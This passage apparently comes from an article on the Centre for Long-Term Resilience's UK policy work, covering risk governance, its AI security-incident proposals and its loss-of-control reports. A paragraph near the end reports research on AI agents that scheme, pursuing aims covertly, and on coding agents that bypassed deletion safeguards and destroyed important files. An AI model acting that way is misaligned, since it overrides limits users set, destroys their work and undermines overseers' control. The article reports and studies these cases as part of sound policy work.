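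In its response to the committee, the UK Government said that a Risk Centre of Excellence in the Treasury was leading its work on risk management and developing a strategy for all departments. It presented this as a response to two other reviews, by Boardman and Maude. Like Ord's scheme, the centre is supposed to raise standards across government, but this is a much weaker role than the one Ord had in mind for a Chief Risk Officer.

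Founders Pledge's list of CLTR's successes does not include a Chief Risk Officer or an independent institute to audit the government's plans. Either would have been a major success for CLTR, and Founders Pledge would surely have mentioned it in a sympathetic profile, so it seems unlikely that CLTR had won either as of 2023. The list also leaves out the international treaty and the change to the Treasury's discount rate, but this is weaker evidence about those two, since the list is short and the government could have acted on them later or for other reasons.

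The House of Lords appointed a new committee on national resilience in January 2026, according to the Hazards Forum (2026), which submitted evidence. The committee's remit included how risks connect across sectors and countries, and where strategic gaps remained. It was due to report by 30 November 2026.

### AI policy since 2023

Since 2023 much of CLTR's public work has been about how Britain should govern AI, but people other than Mercer have signed the main statements. Founders Pledge mentions opinion pieces in the Financial Times and Times Red Box, and oral evidence to a parliamentary committee, but does not say who wrote or gave them. Mercer may have been responsible for some of these. The 2022 paper on resilience is a better guide than CLTR's output on AI to views that are certainly his.

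The government's March 2023 white paper on AI relied on existing regulators and general principles. Within months, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience told the government that events were already making parts of it out of date. In early 2024 the government accepted that the most advanced systems would need "targeted, binding requirements". Whittlestone, Shaffer Shane and Robinson welcomed this in *The UK is heading in the right direction on AI regulation*, but thought ministers were moving too slowly.

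CLTR made its most detailed proposals in *Preparing for AI security incidents*, which it published on 30 September 2025, according to Longterm Wiki's *AI*, a saved copy of CLTR's AI page. Shaffer Shane, by then CLTR's director of AI policy, wrote the report. TIME reported that it appeared during the Labour Party's annual conference and contained 34 proposals that CLTR wanted in the government's long-delayed AI bill.

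The report starts from the possibility that an AI system could disrupt critical infrastructure or help someone carry out a terrorist attack. Officials might need to act within hours, and Shaffer Shane told TIME they could end up pulling levers that are "not really attached to anything". Existing emergency laws are decades old, and the government otherwise depends largely on AI companies' voluntary promises.

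Nathan Gevao's *Preparing for AI Emergencies*, a summary for the law firm Burges Salmon, describes how CLTR would fill the gap. Companies would have to report serious incidents. In a crisis, the government could demand information from them, direct their actions and, if necessary, restrict access to their models. Before any crisis, officials would get better information about threats from the most advanced AI and hold regular exercises with the leading companies. A published AI Security Strategy would bring these measures together. CLTR based the framework on Britain's approach to biological security.

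TIME presented the report as a plan to prepare for the consequences of AI, in contrast to the European Union's AI Act, which regulates the models themselves. That contrast is slightly too simple, since the framework also asks companies to manage known threats in advance. But Shaffer Shane did say that emergency preparedness means accepting "more dangerous models more widely deployed than you would ideally want". This is a retreat from the binding requirements that he and his colleagues had welcomed the year before. It may have been realistic, because the second Trump administration was treating regulation of models as hostile to American business.

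Emergency powers also have limits. A company can shut off a model that runs on its own computers, but nobody can recall one that people have already downloaded. And many of the companies Britain would need to command are based abroad, though a legal duty to cooperate would probably still help with those that have offices in London, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

In December 2025 CLTR published a paper on how Britain could increase its influence in international discussions of AI. In February 2026 it published reports on loss of control, in which an AI system acts outside human control and people cannot easily regain it. One covered what the government should do, and another described a prototype "Loss of Control Observatory" for finding and analysing real incidents.

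One concern of this work is "scheming", in which an AI agent covertly pursues a harmful aim or one its users do not share. In some cases, coding agents bypassed safeguards against deleting files and destroyed important ones. The law firm Trowers & Hamlins attributes findings on scheming jointly to CLTR and the UK AI Security Institute. Losing files is much less serious than the military and infrastructure disasters that worry CLTR, but these cases show that agents in ordinary use can get past the limits people set for them. A system for collecting such cases is therefore worth having even for people who doubt the worst predictions.

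Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI and online safety, has said that loss of control "warrants close attention", according to a House of Lords Library briefing. The Library also notes that Britain has no legislation specific to AI.

The bill that was supposed to contain CLTR's proposed emergency powers had still not appeared in the summer of 2026. In a Lords debate on 4 June, reproduced by Parallel Parliament (2026), Lord Holmes called for an AI bill covering all sectors, and another peer wanted a committee of both Houses to take evidence first.
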